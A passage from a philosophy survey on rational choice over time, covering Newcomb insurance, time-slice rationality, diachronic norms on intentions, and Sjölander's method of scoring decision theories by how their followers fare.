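Another critic, Richard Pettigrew, argues that Rhoda's estimates are dominated even before she faces a sequence of choices. She values a bet that pays 100 on heads at 25 and the same bet on tails at 25, while Eulalie values each at 50. Once the coin lands, one bet is worth 100 and the other nothing. Pettigrew squares the error of each estimate and adds the results, so Rhoda's total is 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 and Eulalie's is 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000, however the coin lands. Buchak points out that having dominated estimates does not mean Rhoda will choose a dominated act. The result also depends on squaring, because the unsquared errors add up to 100 for both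 women.

### Newcomb insurance

Rhoda's difficulty comes from her attitude to risk. Arif Ahmed, in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), describes a case in which a causal decision theory (CDT) agent makes two choices that each look right and that it would reject as a pair. He calls it Newcomb insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After the agent has chosen, and before anyone opens the opaque box, it must bet on whether the prediction was correct. A bet that it was correct wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are:

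| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet correct | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet correct | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A sophisticated CDT agent first works out how it will bet. If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, the agent should bet that she was correct, whichever boxes it took. Knowing this, it compares only the two plans that end with that bet. It takes one box if it thinks she probably expected one, and both if it thinks she probably expected two. But whatever she predicted, taking one box and betting "correct" pays $50 less than taking both and betting "wrong", and taking both and betting "correct" pays $50 less than taking one and betting "wrong". If the agent had to make both choices at once, it would reject the plan it actually carries out.

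Ahmed uses this against a popular argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, which is that people who take one box know they would have got more by taking both. He argues that if that is a fair objection to a single choice, it is an equally fair objection to a sequence of choices, so it also counts against CDT agents.

Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, accepts that the agent's choices conflict with its ranking of plans, even though its desires stay the same and it learns nothing relevant between the two choices, but he denies that this is a fault. Criticism of a single choice rests on the idea that people should do as well as they can in their situation. When choosing boxes, the agent cannot also choose the bet, so it should treat the bet like someone else's act. Likewise, if two people both defect in a prisoner's dilemma, each would have done better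 had both cooperated, but neither could have brought that about alone.

He also denies that the agent's preference reverses. At the first step it would like to take both boxes and bet "wrong", and at the second it still wishes it had that combination, but it could never choose the two together. On his account, ranking whole plans misdescribes the agent's situation because it assumes the agent controls both choices at once.

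The dominated plan is also less costly than it sounds. Schwarz favours a version of CDT on which an agent with several stable options picks the best of them. In this case the agent takes one box and bets "correct", and can expect about $125. If an agent could fix a whole plan in advance and choose its boxes by tossing a coin that the predictor cannot foresee, its best plan by CDT's standards would be to toss the coin and then bet "wrong", which is worth only $75. The plan of taking both boxes and betting "wrong" would usually lose $25, because the predictor would usually foresee it. Unlike the trader's victim, the agent who chooses one step at a time ends up no poorer than the agent who can commit.

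Neal doubts that the case could arise without science fiction. An agent that compares whole plans will discard the two dominated ones and choose between taking one box and taking two, betting on "wrong" either way. Taking one box is worth $75. Taking two is worth 200p − 25 dollars, where p is the probability that the predictor expected the agent to take one. If the predictor is right 80% of the time, an agent about to take one box should set p at 0.8, which makes taking two worth $135. As the agent switches to two boxes, p falls towards 0.2, at which taking two is worth only $15, so the agent switches back.

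Neal imagines a participant who can press a button to change a displayed choice, which becomes final when a hidden timer runs out. The participant keeps pressing, and the final choice depends on accidents such as a thought about dinner or an uncomfortable chair. At the point of balance p is one half, so a predictor who cannot foresee these accidents will be right half of the time, but the case requires her to be right more than three-quarters of the time. Neal concludes that a predictor who sorts people into groups could run Newcomb's problem but not Newcomb insurance. If she simulates participants' thoughts instead, a participant might be the simulation. Neal thinks CDT then supports taking one box and betting "correct", with no change of mind at the second step.

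The instability affects agents that choose between whole plans. Ahmed's sophisticated agent has a stable choice at each step, though Neal wonders whether its first impression of the prediction should determine that choice. Neal's conclusion therefore depends on his requirement that the predictor be equally accurate about everyone who reasons sensibly, including those who choose whole plans. A predictor who admitted only people who choose one step at a time might still achieve that accuracy.

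### One person at two times, or two people

Schwarz compares an agent's later choices to another person's. Brian Hedden turns this comparison into a general theory in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He holds that the attitudes someone ought to have at a time do not directly depend on the attitudes they have at other times. He adds that a person's beliefs about their own past and future attitudes should play the same role as their beliefs about other people's attitudes.

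Hedden gives the example of Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics all day without any new evidence. At a conference, different physicists hold the same range of views. Frank seems irrational and the conference physicists do not. Hedden attributes this contrast to their evidence, although it seems to suggest that people must agree with themselves over time in a way that they need not agree with others. The conference physicists may hold different beliefs because they have different evidence. Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so his beliefs should too. Two physicists with exactly the same evidence would also have to agree.

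One of Hedden's arguments uses puzzles about personal identity. A machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the same person as the woman. Hedden thinks we can know what the Los Angeles duplicate ought to believe without settling this, because her present evidence is enough. His other argument is that being rational means thinking sensibly from one's own perspective, which consists of one's present state of mind. On this view, past attitudes matter only through the traces they have left there.

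Hedden's article is about belief. A review of his later book, *Reasons without Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes how he extends the view to action, so that a rational act is based on the agent's beliefs and desires at the time. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni uses the theory to reject dynamic consistency as a requirement of rationality, and also to reject updateless decision theory and arguments from exploitation over time.

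To see how it helps against those arguments, suppose a couple share a bank account, and the trader meets one of them on day 0 and the other on day 9. If each has the preferences that the impatient agent had on that day, the couple lose the same 11. They coordinated badly, but neither chose irrationally given what he or she wanted. If the agent on day 0 and the agent on day 9 are related in the same way, the agent's loss does not show that either choice was irrational.

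The theory is less convincing about desires than about beliefs. Frank's evidence sets a standard for his beliefs that stays the same all day, but nothing comparable determines what a person should want. Someone who replaced their ambition with a new one every hour might, on this view, be perfectly rational at every moment and never achieve anything. Hedden can say that such a person is unfortunate, or that some of the ambitions are unreasonable in themselves, but not that the switching is the problem.

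### Requirements on people who act over time

Opponents of the time-slice view usually argue from the purpose of intentions. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, points out that people have limited time and information for deliberating and cannot reopen every question whenever they act. He proposes that someone who knows this, remembers an intention correctly and believes it is still well supported ought to keep it, unless they replace it with another that they think equally well supported. Instead of going through the reasons again, they can usually just judge that they are in no better position to decide than before. The sleeper at six has the same facts as in the evening and a less clear head, so under this requirement the sleeper ought to get up.

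Ferrero's other requirement applies to activities that take time, such as writing a book. People who intend to complete such an activity must believe that, as long as they have the ability and opportunity, they will keep approving of it to the end. Someone who expects to have to force or trick a reluctant later self does not meet this requirement, although Ferrero allows reminders and other gentle prompts.

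This view may not differ from Hedden's as much as it first appears to. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if a person can break it without breaking any requirement that holds at a single time. Ferrero concedes that his own requirements may not be irreducibly diachronic. They apply to a person's current intention and beliefs, so a sleeper who forgot the plan overnight would break neither requirement by staying in bed. A sleeper who now believes the plan was a mistake would not break the requirement to keep it either. Ferrero leaves open whether any requirement of this kind can deal with strong temptation.

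Michael Bratman has proposed a stricter requirement, under which it is always irrational to drop an intention while remaining confident that one's reasons adequately support it. This would keep Abraham to his plan, whereas Ferrero's requirement lets him turn back if he thinks turning back is just as well supported. Ferrero argues that continuing merely because of the effort already made would be the sunk-cost fallacy. He accepts that constant switching wastes time, but thinks this supports a general habit of sticking to plans and does not make each switch irrational. His position is easier to defend case by case, but it implies that Abraham is not irrational at the foot of the mountain, even though he ends up worse off than if he had stayed at home.

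Other defenders propose requirements on what happens between moments. Podgorski (2016) favours requirements on processes, such as reasoning, over requirements on a person's states at different times. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that people are required to fill in the details of their partial plans. Someone who decides to visit a friend in the spring, for example, must at some point choose a date. This may well be a real requirement, but it does not forbid reversals, since a person can fill in every detail of a plan and then abandon it.

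### A good disposition and an irrational act

Even if people who never reverse their plans clearly did better, it might still be irrational to keep a particular plan. Parfit held that it can be rational to make oneself act irrationally. The man facing the robber was sensible to take the drug, but what he said under its influence was not sensible, even though it saved his children.

Parfit's claim limits what the argument from exploitation can establish. The impatient agent's losses give it a good reason on day 0 to become resolute, if it can, but they do not show that swapping back on day 9, when it prefers the earlier reward, is a mistake. By then it has paid the first fee, and keeping the later claim will not recover that fee.

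Gauthier's test tells people to carry out a plan if they are better off than if they had never adopted it. A supporter of the test can object that the drug is a poor comparison, because it stops the man from reasoning, whereas a resolute person still reasons and has adopted a more successful way of doing so. That difference is real, but the objection assumes that a way of reasoning worth having cannot lead to mistaken acts, and it may.

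The dispute may affect how people behave. A traveller who believes that paying the driver in town would be irrational will probably find it harder to become someone who pays. This gives the traveller a reason to want to believe that paying is rational, but it is not evidence that paying is rational. Bratman's later work offers a way to avoid the conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that when rationality calls for keeping a plan, a person may be under rational pressure to change the preference that opposes it. The preference itself would then be a mistake, as well as acting on it.

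### Judging theories by how their followers fare

To say that one kind of agent does better than another, we need a measure of success. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, considers a policymaker who could make a whole population follow one decision theory, perhaps through education. A theory's score is the average utility people would get if everyone followed it.

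Sjölander proves that CDT scores at least as well as evidential decision theory (EDT), assuming that agents have correct models of the probabilities their theory uses and that the theory people follow affects their utility only through what it leads them to do. On the same assumptions, a third theory, which Sjölander calls personal decision theory, does at least as well as any other. Under this theory, agents should maximise their own outcome instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking would benefit 60% of people and harm the rest. Under CDT as Sjölander defines it, everyone should smoke, while correctly informed followers of personal decision theory smoke only if they are among the 60%.

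The second assumption is the one that fails in Newcomb's problem. A predictor who can detect which theory someone follows will put money in the box, or leave it out, because of the theory itself. Let Δ be the amount by which following CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that she predicts two boxes. CDT scores higher only if

Δ < x/z,

where x is the small prize and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000, the limit is 0.001. If she correctly detects 99% of the followers of each theory, Δ is 0.98 and EDT followers average $979,000 more. If she looks only at facts that the theory does not influence, Δ is zero and CDT followers average $1,000 more. A CDT agent rewriting its own decision procedure would apply the same limit, because it asks the policymaker's question about itself.

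That similarity gives an EDT supporter reason to object. Suppose the predictor looks only at education and expects graduates to take both boxes, and most graduates follow CDT. EDT followers will then be richer on average than CDT followers. Yet persuading a graduate to follow EDT would cost that graduate $1,000, since the prediction would stay the same. Sjölander's score counts only the effect of persuading people, so it applies a causal standard from the start. It also averages over everyone, so a theory could score well in the Bomb case even though following it kills the rare person who sees the bomb.

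Sjölander's model covers single decisions and leaves sequences to later work. Extending it to reversals would mean deciding which of an agent's utilities to count when its preferences change. A theory that has the impatient agent wait for the 150 does better by the agent's day 0 values than one that has it take the 100, but worse by its day 10 values. The trader's case does not raise this problem, because on either day's values the agent would have done better to refuse both trades and keep the 100 it already had.
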